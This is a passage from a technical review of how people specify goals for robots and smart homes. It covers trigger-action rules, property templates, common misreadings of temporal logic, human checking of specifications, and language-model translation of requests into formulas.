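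| Trade-off explanations | Odds about 3.8 times higher | Confidence up by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4 |

The split between how people rated an explanation and how well they judged updates with it is sharpest in the study by Solomon and colleagues. People rated replays of the corrected board highest for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, yet those who saw these replays accepted most of the harmful updates. The rating was reasonable, since the replay did show the effect of their feedback on that board, but it didn't show the effect on other boards.

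People can also stay confident when their answers get worse. In the trade-off study, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.7 times lower when the robot had the wrong priorities, but confidence hardly changed. In the test by Towers and colleagues, confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with video clips, where accuracy rose from 31% among "unconfident" answers to 60% among "very confident" ones.

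Narayan noticed a possible reason during pilot sessions, where people often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. An example that exposes a mistake may teach people more even though it feels worse. Ratings can also depend on when people learn their scores. In the study of multi-agent diagrams, people learned their scores before giving ratings, which should have brought the ratings closer to the scores, but only one rating improved.

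### States that a summary leaves out

A summary made from recorded runs can't include a state that never occurred, and it can omit a dangerous state that did. HIGHLIGHTS, for example, scores states using the agent's own action values, which may be wrong. If the delivery robot has learned that a wet patch near the stairs is harmless, all its actions there have similar values, so the state scores close to zero. Comparing the robot with a second agent won't reveal the problem if both have learned the same thing.

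The clips are also deliberately selected, so they can't replace the hundreds of ordinary runs needed to rule out a rare failure. If the policy is stochastic, a clip shows only one of the actions the policy might have taken.

Viewers guess what the agent does in states they haven't seen by assuming that it follows some sensible rule everywhere. This assumption explains why people could predict the recycling robot so well after 25 examples, and why the robot that drove backwards confused them. Viewers can't confirm the assumption from the clips alone. Five clips of 20 states each cover at most 100 of the delivery robot's 8,000 states. About $5^{7900}$ deterministic policies match all five clips exactly, including some that never deliver a parcel from any other part of the floor.

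## Writing rules compared with stating what must hold

Millions of people have written small policies by hand to automate their homes. Services such as IFTTT ("if this, then that") let them write rules like "IF the doorbell rings, THEN send me an email". Some services also allow a condition, as in "IF the doorbell rings WHILE nobody is home, THEN send me an email". A set of such rules is a deterministic policy. In the many situations where no rule applies, the home does nothing, and the person who wrote the rules may never have thought about those situations.

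The alternative is to state a property, something that must always or never be true, and let a program work out the rules. Smart homes are simple enough for researchers to compare the two approaches directly.

### The missing rule

Suppose someone wants the window closed whenever it rains. The obvious rule is "IF it begins to rain, THEN close the window". Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AutoTap*, use this example to show how a sensible rule can fall short. The home has four possible states, since it is either raining or dry and the window is either open or closed. Only one of them, raining with the window open, is forbidden, but the home can enter it in two ways:

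| State before | Event | Does the obvious rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, window open | Rain begins | Yes |
| Raining, window closed | A person or another rule opens the window | No |

If someone opens the window while it is raining, it stays open until someone closes it or the rain stops and starts again. The missing rule is "IF the window opens WHILE it is raining, THEN close the window".

The delivery robot could have the same problem. The rule "IF the battery falls to 3, THEN go to the dock" does not trigger if the battery is already at 2 when someone switches the robot on.

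### Events, states and actions that last

In *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming*, Huang and Cakmak (2015) studied how well people distinguish events, which happen at one moment ("it begins to rain"), from states, which last ("it is raining"). They also separated actions that end by themselves, such as sending an email or brewing coffee, from sustained actions, such as turning on the lights, which last until something reverses them.

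In the first study, 60 people read rules and said when each action would start and end. When an event turned the lights on, an average of 56% said the lights would stay on. When the trigger was a state, such as "if it is raining", only 33% did. Most of the others expected the lights to go off by themselves, which doesn't happen in these systems.

In a second study, 42 people wrote rules. One task was to keep the thermostat off unless the outside temperature fell below 40°F, and then to set it to 72°F. Thirty-three people wrote only the rule that sets the thermostat, and six also wrote the rule that turns it off again. Huang and Cakmak suggest that people left out the second rule because they expected the heating to stop by itself. That probably explains only some of the omissions, because when the same people read a similar rule about snow, only 15 of the 42 expected the thermostat to turn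 off when the snow stopped. Many of the others may not have thought about what happens when the weather changes back.

Another task was to send an email on days when the person got to work by 9:00. Half of the participants wrote "If I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am". This rule requires two events to happen at the same instant, so it sends no email if the person arrives at 8:50. Nine people wrote the correct version, which checks at 9:00 whether the person is already at work.

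These results depend partly on wording, and most participants had never heard of IFTTT. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023), a later study of how people interpret triggers, also links the confusion to the if-then format, which doesn't distinguish events from states. Huang and Cakmak propose clearer wording, such as "as long as" for states, and a prompt that offers to write the reversing rule.

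### Repairing faulty rules

People also find it hard to fix rules after seeing them go wrong. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, had 30 people repair faulty rules in a simulated 3-D home, for a total of 84 hours. Ten of them worked without help on five tasks. On four of the tasks, at most two of the ten found a fully correct repair. On the fifth, which only required changing a time, five did.

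In 21 of the 50 unaided sessions, people misunderstood what IF, WHILE or THEN meant, and none of those sessions ended in a fully correct repair. For example, some people added "WHILE the clock is 10pm" to a rule because they wanted it to run at 10pm as well, but the condition kept it from running at almost any other time. Others tried to keep a blind shut at night by adding a rule to close it at 10pm, but the original rule could still open it later. Programming experience was sometimes a hindrance. Seven people gave up on a garage door task because they wanted to use a loop, which these rules don't allow, and six of them had programmed before.

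The other 20 people had help from a program that proposed changes to the rules. Ten of them marked moments on a timeline when a device had acted wrongly or failed to act. This led to significantly better repairs on three of the five tasks. For the other ten, the program inferred the mistakes from manual corrections, such as closing a blind that had just opened. This method helped significantly on only one task, and it worked poorly when people discovered a problem hours later, because they had made no correction at the time.

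In 10 of the 100 assisted sessions, people rejected every correct repair the program offered. One person thought adding a condition would make a blind open more often, when it would make it open less often. So even when a program writes the rules, people still need to understand them if they have to approve the result.

### How a program turns a property into rules

AutoTap lets people state properties by filling in templates such as "[state] should never be active while [state]" from menus. It translates each property into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and then produces rules as follows:

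1. List the possible states of the relevant devices and surroundings, and the events that lead from one state to another.
2. Find every event that would take the home from a permitted state into a forbidden one.
3. For each such event, write a rule that responds with an action leading straight out of the forbidden state.
4. Reject actions that the home can't carry out, such as stopping the rain, and actions that would violate another property. Avoid simply undoing the event if another action would work.
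5. Remove unnecessary conditions and merge similar rules.

For the window, step 2 finds the two events in the table above, and step 3 gives one rule for each. The resident can still open the window in dry weather, because the rules block only what the property forbids. The guarantee assumes that devices respond immediately and never fail.

More than one set of rules can satisfy the same property. For the correct properties that people wrote in the experiment described below, AutoTap found an average of 2.13 sets. In one case it found 27, because each of three rules could open any of three windows. A resident might well care which window opens. The program can ask the resident or choose at random.

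The method is also much simpler than the planning a delivery robot needs. It handles only the step into a forbidden state, which it tries to reverse with a single action. If the battery must never go flat, the step to prevent is the drop from level 1 to 0, and no action afterwards can help. The robot has to head for the dock many moves earlier. AutoTap's rules also don't include how likely an event is, so AutoTap can't trade a small risk against a long delay.

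### The direct comparison

Zhang, He and colleagues tested whether people express their wishes more accurately as properties than as rules. They randomly assigned 78 people to write one or the other and gave each person 7 of 14 tasks. Both groups completed a short tutorial and chose from the same events and states. Two researchers then judged whether each answer produced the intended behaviour, including in unusual cases.

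People who wrote properties were correct more often on all 14 tasks, and the difference was significant on five. Each task had only about 20 answers per group, so the study could easily have missed real differences on some of the other nine.

The clearest example is a robot vacuum that gets stuck on the curtain's drawstring when the curtain is open. Someone writing properties needs only one, which is that the vacuum should never be on while the curtain is open. Someone writing rules needs two, for instance one that closes the curtain when the vacuum starts and another that stops the vacuum when the curtain opens. Under 5% of the people who wrote rules included both, while over 55% of those who wrote properties succeeded.

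Properties led to a new kind of mistake on the same task. Some people wrote that "the curtain is open" and "the vacuum is on" should *always* occur together. Formally, this means the two must be both true or both false, so opening the curtain would start the vacuum. A program that followed this property would cause the problem the person wanted to prevent.

Writing properties also didn't ensure that people covered every case. One task needed either two properties or six rules, and everyone missed some cases. In another, the vacuum had to wait while guests were over and clean later, but most people forgot to make it start again.

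The advantage came mainly from tasks that needed several rules. When one rule was enough, as in keeping a room from getting too hot, the groups often performed about equally well. The choice of tasks also favoured properties, because the researchers based them on a survey that invited people to think in properties. It asked 71 owners of smart devices to list things that should be true "at all times", such as the stove being off when nobody is home. The experiment therefore doesn't show what share of everyday wishes would be easier to state as properties.

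People didn't find properties easier to use, either. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, they rated the property interface 63.2 on average and the rule interface 70.4 (p = 0.052).

### How wording affects properties

McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, surveyed 447 smart-home users. They had 174 of them fill in templates for properties, including the one about rain and the window. For that goal, success depended heavily on the template:

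| Template | Correct |
|---|---|
| I always/never want … | 98% |
| … should always/never be active | 91% |
| … should always/never be active while … | 67% |
| … and … should always/never occur together | 37% |

The last template works only with "never". Of the people who chose "never", 89% filled in the template correctly, so more than half of the group must have chosen "always". Choosing "always" repeats the mistake from the vacuum task, with a new goal and new participants. McCall and colleagues think people read "always occur together" as "if one, then the other", when it also requires the reverse.

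Other goals were harder. Nobody correctly filled in "Whenever … make sure that …" for the goal of keeping a room below 73°F at night. Yet when people chose the most natural-sounding of several completed templates, this one was among the top two in every scenario that included it. Designers who picked templates by popularity could therefore choose one that people often misuse.

The survey didn't compare properties with rules, so it doesn't replicate the main AutoTap result. But the other 273 people did a related task in which they had to add a missing rule. In a scenario about a window, 19% succeeded when told only that a rule was missing. When also told the state in which the home needed the rule, 50% succeeded. With a full record of the events leading up to that state, only 20% succeeded. People seem to benefit most from a short description of the situation they overlooked.

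More recent systems let people describe automations in ordinary language. *Bridging the gap between natural user expression with complex automation programming* (2024) notes that people without technical training must understand event logic to write rules. *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (2026) describes earlier work that uses language models to turn underspecified requests into device routines. A resident would still have to check that the routine matches the request.

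### Checking rules by their behaviour

Small differences between rules can be hard to notice. *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Alice wants her front door locked whenever she is asleep or it is night. Her rules lock the door when she falls asleep and when night begins. Another rule relocks the door if someone unlocks it, but only when she is asleep and it is also night. Someone can therefore unlock the door during an afternoon nap and leave it unlocked. Replacing the relocking rule with two, one for sleep and one for night, fixes this. A third version of the rules looks different from the corrected one but behaves identically.

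The researchers had 107 people compare similar sets of rules in six tasks. Each person used one of five displays:

- the rules alone;
- the rules with differences in the text highlighted;
- flowcharts of situations in which the outcomes differ;
- questions about which outcome the person wants in those situations;
- the properties that each set of rules guarantees.

People got an average of only 2.9 tasks right. The rules alone were good enough for short programs, but the flowcharts and questions generally helped with long, complicated ones. Across all six tasks, people did significantly better with either the flowcharts or the questions than with any other display, including the list of properties.

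The properties worked well when the goal was itself a general guarantee, such as having only one device on at a time. They worked badly when the rules guaranteed nothing that fitted a template, because the display then had no properties to show, and a few people concluded that the two programs were the same. Properties may therefore be a good way to state a goal but a poor way to check every consequence of the resulting rules. Nobody in the study did both, and the researchers designed the tasks to bring out each display's strengths.

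The displays did not significantly affect how long people took, how confident they were or how they rated usability. People who saw only the rules got fewer tasks right than those who saw the flowcharts, but were about as confident.

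## Goals in temporal logic and how well people read them

AutoTap turned its users' templates into linear temporal logic (LTL), which engineers who plan for robots often write themselves. An LTL formula describes which runs are acceptable and leaves the choice of actions to the planner, so one formula can replace thousands of policy entries. But the planner follows the formula as written, and people often misread their own formulas.

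### The operators

LTL formulas are built from statements that are true or false at each step of a run, such as "the door is open". Formulas combine these statements with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "implies" (→). Four more operators specify when a formula must hold. In the traces below, commas separate steps and the last step repeats forever.

| Formula | Meaning | True of | False of |
|---|---|---|---|
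| G open | The door is always open | open, open, open | open, shut, open |
| F open | The door is open at least once, now or later | shut, shut, open | shut, shut, shut |
| X open | The door is open at the next step | shut, open, shut | open, shut, open |
| waiting U open | The door eventually opens, and the robot waits at every step before that | waiting, waiting, open | waiting, waiting, waiting |

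Without an operator, "open" refers only to the first step.

The delivery robot's wish, to deliver the parcel and never run out of charge, becomes

$$\mathrm{F}\,\text{delivered} \;\wedge\; \mathrm{G}\,\neg\text{flat}.$$

The second half also covers the time after delivery. If only the trip matters, a better formula is $\neg\text{flat}\;\mathrm{U}\;\text{delivered}$, which is true once the parcel arrives, provided the battery has not gone flat before then. This formula is co-safe, meaning that whenever it is true, some finite part of the run is enough to show it. The original second half is not co-safe, because no finite run can show that the battery will never go flat.

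Signal temporal logic (STL) adds numbers and time bounds. For example,

$$\mathrm{F}_{[0,60]}(\text{distance} < 1) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{G}_{[0,60]}(\text{battery} \ge 2)$$

requires the robot to reach the recipient within 60 steps and keep its battery at 2 or above throughout. Operators can also be nested. The formula $\mathrm{F}_{[0,40]}\,\mathrm{G}_{[0,5]}(\text{battery} \ge 5)$ is true if, at some point in the first 40 steps, the battery begins a stretch of six readings at 5 or above.

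### From a formula to a policy

Suppose the robot has to visit the mailroom before it delivers. The formula is

$$\neg\text{flat}\;\mathrm{U}\;\big(\text{mailroom} \wedge (\neg\text{flat}\;\mathrm{U}\;\text{delivered})\big).$$

A planner uses it as follows:

1. Turn the formula into an automaton, a small diagram that tracks progress. This one has four states: "start", "visited", "done" and "failed". The mailroom moves it from "start" to "visited", and the recipient's cell then moves it to "done". If the battery goes flat first, it moves to "failed".
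2. Pair each state of the MDP with each state of the automaton.
3. Find the policy with the highest probability of reaching "done".

The best probability of success from robot state $s$ and automaton state $q$ satisfies

$$V(s,q) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s',q'),$$

where $q'$ is the automaton's state once the robot has arrived in $s'$. The value is 1 in "done" and 0 in "failed".

Pairing the robot's 8,000 states with the two unfinished automaton states gives 16,000 pairs, the same number a modeller would get by adding a "has visited the mailroom" variable by hand. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) points out that this extra memory comes from the formula, so no expert has to design it. The pairing also preserves the probabilities of runs, so standard planning methods still work. But the resulting policy has a separate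 mode for each automaton state, as *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) explains. In the same cell, with the same battery level, the robot may go west before it has visited the mailroom and east afterwards, so someone reading the policy has two tables to understand.

Voloshin and colleagues describe a task that never ends, in which a robot has to keep walking between a coffee room and an office. The automaton for this task has states that it must visit infinitely often. The planner looks for parts of the paired model where the robot can stay forever while making those visits, and maximises the probability of reaching one of these parts.

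The formula removes the need to choose a penalty for a flat battery. The planner now picks the one of the two corner-to-corner policies that stops at the dock, whereas it skipped charging when the penalty was mistakenly set at 5.

### What the probability leaves open

Policies that behave very differently can have the same probability of success. Suppose the robot starts fully charged on a dock three moves from the recipient, with no door in the way. Going straight there succeeds with probability 1. So does a stochastic policy that stays on the dock with probability 0.999 at each step, though it waits about 1,000 steps on average. The formula has no deadline, so a planner that uses only the probability of success ranks the two policies equally.

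The goal also leaves behaviour after success unspecified. In a proof in *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (2020), the policy can take any available action once a run has satisfied the formula, because later actions can't change the probability of satisfying it. The same is true once a run can no longer satisfy the formula, so the goal doesn't discourage a robot that has failed from doing further damage.

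Sometimes every policy has zero probability of satisfying the goal. If a robot makes deliveries forever and each trip carries at least a 1% risk of a flat battery, the probability of never going flat is 0 whatever the robot does. A planner that scores policies by this probability can't distinguish a 1% risk per trip from a 34% risk. *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints* (2017) handles tasks that are only partly feasible by looking for policies that satisfy them with high probability over long periods, and letting the robot recover from a bad state and continue.

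A common way to choose among tied policies is to add a cost. In *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011) had the planner satisfy the formula with probability 1 where possible, and then minimise the expected cost between repeated visits to a chosen kind of place. Voloshin and colleagues first find all the policies with the highest probability of success, whatever that probability is, and then pick the one with the lowest cost. This gives the formula strict priority over cost, so the planner would have to accept an extra hour of charging if it raised the chance of delivery by one in a million.

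"Infinitely often" is a weak requirement, even when the planner also minimizes cost. Suppose a patrol robot can follow a short loop or a longer one that includes a required checkpoint. If it always takes the short loop, it fails the task. If it takes the longer loop with a tiny probability each time, it visits the checkpoint infinitely often with probability 1, at almost the same average cost as never going. Voloshin and colleagues use a similar example to show that a slightly random policy can get arbitrarily close to the lowest cost. The visits could still be far too rare for a designer who wanted them hourly.

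### When the robot cannot meet every goal

A person may have several temporal goals that the robot can't all achieve. One solution is to maximise the probability of one goal and set a minimum for another. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, show that this can require both memory and randomness. In their example, the agent should reach place A as often as possible but must visit B with probability at least 0.9. It is equally likely to start in either of two positions:

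- From the first, it can try for B, with a 10% chance of success on each try, or go to A and stay there for good. The best plan is to keep trying until it has visited B and then go to A, so it has to remember whether it has been to B.
- From the second, it can go to A or B but never leave afterwards. It should choose A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8.

Overall, it reaches A with probability 0.6 and B with exactly 0.9. Without the coin toss, it would have to choose B every time from the second position and reach A only half the time. Xuan and Wang prove that, for co-safe goals, an optimal policy needs only three modes: one for balancing the two goals until the agent has met either of them, and one for pursuing each goal if it is the one left.

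Alternatively, the person can rank the outcomes. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) allows partial orders, which leave some outcomes unranked relative to each other, since people may be unable or unwilling to compare every pair.

Suppose the delivery robot should deliver a parcel and check a fire exit. Its user prefers doing both to doing either one alone, and prefers either one to doing neither. They haven't said whether the parcel or the exit matters more. Three policies produce these outcomes:

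| Policy | Both | Parcel only | Exit only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 40% | 30% | 0% | 30% |

One way to compare policies is by their probability of getting each outcome or something better. Policy 1 beats policy 3 because it is more likely to achieve both goals (50% against 40%), to deliver the parcel (80% against 70%) and to check the exit (50% against 40%). Policies 1 and 2 are incomparable, since one is better for the parcel and the other for the exit. The planner can return either, because no policy in the table beats them. Rahmani and colleagues prove that finding such unbeaten policies is equivalent to solving a planning problem with several objectives, where the aim is to find policies that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024)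 extends the approach to three ways of comparing policies.

If the user adds that the parcel matters more, policy 1 is better than policy 2. But even a complete ranking of outcomes doesn't always determine which policy is better. A fourth policy might do both tasks 60% of the time and neither 40% of the time. It is more likely than policy 1 to lead to the best outcome, but also more likely to lead to the worst. Choosing between them requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another.

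### Common misreadings of LTL

All of this assumes that the formulas mean what their author intended. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began studying that assumption for *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

They first collected likely misunderstandings from 90 students in a logic course. They then tested 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most questions were about a panel of coloured lights. When people translated formulas into English, the two student groups got 23% and 24% wrong and the researchers 15%. When they wrote formulas from English, which is the more important skill for conveying intent, both student groups got 47% wrong and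 the researchers 28%.

The main mistakes are below, each with a trace that reveals it. "None" means no light is on, and the last step again repeats forever.

| Mistake | Formula and intended meaning | Trace | Formula is | Person expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated "always" | red → F blue: "whenever red is on, blue is on then or later" | none, red, none | True | False |
| Unstated "eventually" | red: "red comes on at some point" | none, red, none | False | True |
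| "Until" with no ending | red U blue: "red stays on unless blue comes on" | red, red, red | False | True |
| "Until" as a switch | red U blue: "red goes off when blue comes on" | red, red and blue, none | True | False |
| Wrong moment | red ∧ blue: "red, and then blue" | red, blue, none | False | True |
| Extra operator | (G red) U ¬red: "red stays on until it goes off" | red, red, none | False | True |
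| Assuming the first occurrence | F(red ∧ X G ¬red): "red is on exactly once" | red, none, red, none | True | False |

When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was leaving out "always" (G), which can make a requirement ineffective. Suppose a designer wants the robot to go to a dock whenever its battery is low, but writes "low → F docked" without the G. The robot starts with a full battery, so "low" is false at the first step and the formula is true whatever happens next. The planner would report a 100% chance of success for every policy, including one that never charges.

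About half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who reasoned aloud, made the mistake involving an "until" with no ending. Four of the researchers made the last mistake in the table. A correct formula for "exactly once" is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), which also keeps the light off before the one step when it is on.

The questions were abstract, and participants were supposed to answer them without a tool to check their formulas. Three of the four groups also came from the same course. But *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later paper by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, found similar mistakes among students in two other courses and people connected with a symposium on temporal logic. The symposium group wrote 34% of their formulas incorrectly. Beginners in an embedded systems course got 66% wrong before any lecture on LTL and 63% wrong on a harder set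 of questions afterwards.

That study also covered a version of LTL for runs that end, as the delivery robot's do. This version uses the same symbols, but "next" requires another step to exist. No finite run in which red comes on can satisfy the formula G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)), because each step with red on requires red to be on again two steps later. Some people mistakenly described the formula as a light that blinks.

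The researchers have since built an online tutor around these mistakes. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, report that about 254 users answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. The unstated "always" was again the most common mistake, at 29% of wrong answers. That share partly reflects the tutor's design, because the tutor builds its wrong options from known mistakes and asks more questions about each user's weak points.

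### Judging whether a specification is good enough

Someone approving a robot has a harder task than translating a formula. They have to decide whether every run that satisfies it would be acceptable. Siu and colleagues tested this with their 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 cases, consisting of a map for a game of capture the flag and an STL specification for the blue team's movements. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never moved. People chose among three answers:

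- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

The average accuracy of 45% is above the 33% expected from random guessing, but below the score of about 50% that a person would have got by approving everything, since half of the specifications were valid. People leaned towards approval, judging valid specifications correctly more often than not but missing most of the cases where a specification allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. This kind of error is bad in a safety check because it lets dangerous specifications through.

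Participants saw each specification as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. They tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so the symbols can't be the only source of difficulty. Length and nesting made no significant difference either, although the specifications were all fairly short. People more familiar with formal methods scored slightly higher (a correlation of 0.28).

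People's confidence barely predicted their accuracy. They were only 0.09 standard deviations more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, and those familiar with formal methods were very confident either way.

Siu and colleagues also looked for evidence behind claims that temporal logic is easy for people to interpret. They found 25 papers published between 2012 and 2022 that made such claims. Three cited supporting research from the social sciences, and none had tested the claim on anyone besides the authors. The researchers ran only one search of one database, so they could have missed some tests. They do describe a few earlier experiments on people with formal training. In one, students of a specification language called Z interpreted 89% of symbols correctly but only 63% of incomplete operations.

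### A second experiment, with practice

In *Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgement by having them work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications. This time blue had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red player, and people answered only "valid" or "invalid".

A control group only judged whether a specification was valid. Before answering, two other groups had to draw three routes that satisfied the specification and won if they thought it was valid, or one that satisfied it but lost if they thought it was invalid. For one of these groups, a program checked whether each route satisfied the specification.

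Accuracy was 62% in the control group, 66% for people who drew routes without the checker and 67% for those who had it. The differences were not significant (p = 0.453), even though drawing routes roughly doubled the time people took. The study shows that one session of practice produced no large gain, but with around 15 people per group, it could easily have missed an improvement of five or ten percentage points.

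The routes help explain why. Without the checker, 34% of the routes people drew broke the specification, so some people had misunderstood the rules. But when a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They understood the rules well enough to find winning routes but missed a losing one. Three winning routes can't show that every allowed route wins. One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the specification would stop it.

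The two experiments differ too much for the rise from 45% to 65% to count as progress:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Accuracy from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Cases per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |

Average accuracy was 12 percentage points above random guessing in the first experiment and 15 in the second. Excluding eight people who had given up probably raised the second experiment's average, while its longer specifications may have lowered it. Accuracy in the second experiment did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the tendency towards approval may depend on the task or the number of answer choices.

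People do better with some other uses of temporal logic. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants with no training in logic did well at writing and interpreting formal queries about an agent's behaviour. But some ignored the constraints in a query, and a safety specification consists mostly of constraints. People also use queries to find examples of a behaviour, whereas to approve a specification they must rule out every bad run.

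Hurley and colleagues suggest having a program find and show the reviewer borderline runs, which satisfy the specification but may violate the person's intent. Language models can now also write the formula, but *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) still describes checking by non-experts as a central challenge.

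## Translating ordinary language into a formal goal and checking it with examples

People who find temporal logic hard to write can describe what they want in ordinary language and have a language model write the formula. They still have to check the formula, but they may not be able to read it, so several recent tools ask them to judge examples of behaviour instead.

### From a sentence to a plan

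Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, built a system that covers every step:

1. The user types a request. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, give the example "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2".
2. A language model translates the request into LTL. Here the right formula is F street5 ∧ G ¬lot2.
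3. Fixed rules turn the formula back into English, and the user confirms or rejects the result.
4. A program turns the formula into an automaton, pairs it with a model of the robot and computes a controller.

The check in step 3 may miss mistakes, since Siu and colleagues found that people judged specifications no better in English than in symbols.

Several things can make a formula fail to match what someone wants. Suppose a person tells the delivery robot, "When the battery is low, go to the dock."

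- The translation may be faulty. For example, G(docked → low) has the condition backwards. It only forbids docking when the battery isn't low, so a robot that never charges satisfies it.
- The sentence may be ambiguous. The robot might have to dock before it delivers anything, or it might only have to dock at some point.
- The person may not have decided what they want. If the battery runs low one cell from the recipient, they may not know whether the robot should turn back.

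A better language model would make fewer faulty translations, but it still couldn't reliably resolve an ambiguity without asking the person what they meant. If the person hasn't decided what they want in a particular case, asking helps only if they then decide.

In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) call a formula erroneous if no expert would accept it as a reading of the original sentence, and they call a sentence ambiguous if experts could accept formulas with different meanings.

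Ambiguity turns up even in technical writing. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tested 64 hemodialysis requirements by formalising each one five times. For 12 of them, a logic solver found that the versions disagreed and produced a concrete situation illustrating each disagreement. After the researchers' tool clarified the wording, all the versions agreed, though this doesn't show that they matched what the requirements' author meant.

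The details people haven't decided are often about timing. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a study of robots that help people dress, found that writing requirements formally exposed assumptions about time that the English had left implicit or vague. Someone who knows the task has to choose the time limits, because the English requirements don't state them.

### How often language models translate correctly

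Tests published in 2026 give very different scores. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* used 15 requirements from software documents, and researchers judged each formula by hand. Bayat and colleagues generated 897 formulas at random, added 578 rewritten versions, and described each of the 1,475 in English in four ways. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on an existing benchmark. In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested seven older models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on sentences from *Little Tricky Logic* and textbooks.

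| Study | Test sentences | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|
| *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* | 15 requirements, five tries each | GPT 5.2: 83%; Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 81%; Claude Opus 4.5: 75% |
| Bayat and colleagues | 5,900 descriptions | Claude Opus 4.7: 69%; GPT-5.5: 67%; GPT-5.4: 59% |
| Wang and colleagues | LTL sentences at three levels of difficulty | GPT-5.2: 35% to 50% |
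| Danso and colleagues | 447 sentences | Average: 24%; best models: over 61% |

GPT-5.2 scored 83% in one test and at most 50% in another, so the scores depend heavily on the test. The researchers who judged formulas by hand accepted any sound reading of a requirement. The benchmark that Wang and colleagues used compares each answer with a single reference formula, and 114 of its sentences are paired with conflicting reference formulas. A much smaller model trained for this kind of translation errs on only about 2% of that benchmark, probably because it has learned the benchmark's conventions.

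The random formulas are also unlike most requests. They have up to 80 symbols and use placeholders such as "prop1" in place of streets or batteries. Accuracy fell as the formulas became longer and more deeply nested. Some failures came from the English descriptions, which language models had paraphrased. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that every model had got wrong and rewrote 29.3% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

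In the tests by Danso and colleagues, models scored best when asked to build the formula as Python code. The most common serious mistake was applying a temporal operator to the wrong part of the sentence. Newer models have come out since all these tests and would probably do better.

Even short requirements can be hard to translate. One of the 15 requirements allowed manual override except under two conditions. Models often wrote that override is permitted if neither condition holds, but that formula doesn't forbid override when one of them does, as the requirement intended. Across the six models in that study, only 17% of the formulas for this requirement were correct.

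Asking a model for several formulas makes it more likely that one is right, but someone then has to recognise which one. GPT 5.2 was right on 83% of single tries, and for 93% of the requirements at least one of its five tries was right.

### Declining to translate or asking for help

A filter can also keep formulas that are likely to be wrong from reaching the planner. Wang and colleagues' filter gives each formula a suspicion score based on two checks. In the first, a language model turns the formula back into English and another compares the result with the request. In the second, the translator repeats the translation five times to see how often the results agree. Neither check is enough alone. In tests with STL, 37.5% of the translations that came out the same every time were still wrong.

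To decide how much suspicion to tolerate, the method uses past translations whose correct answers are known. If there are $n$ of them and $k$ wrong ones would pass at a given threshold, the method picks the most permissive threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the risk the designer allows. With 200 past translations and $\alpha = 0.10$, at most 19 wrong ones may pass. The method then guarantees that, on average, the chance that a new formula is both wrong and accepted is at most 10%.

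This guarantee limits wrong formulas as a share of all requests, including those the filter withholds, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be higher. At a 10% limit, the filter accepted 34.7% of the STL translations. If errors hit that limit, 29% of the formulas reaching the planner would be wrong (0.10 ÷ 0.347).

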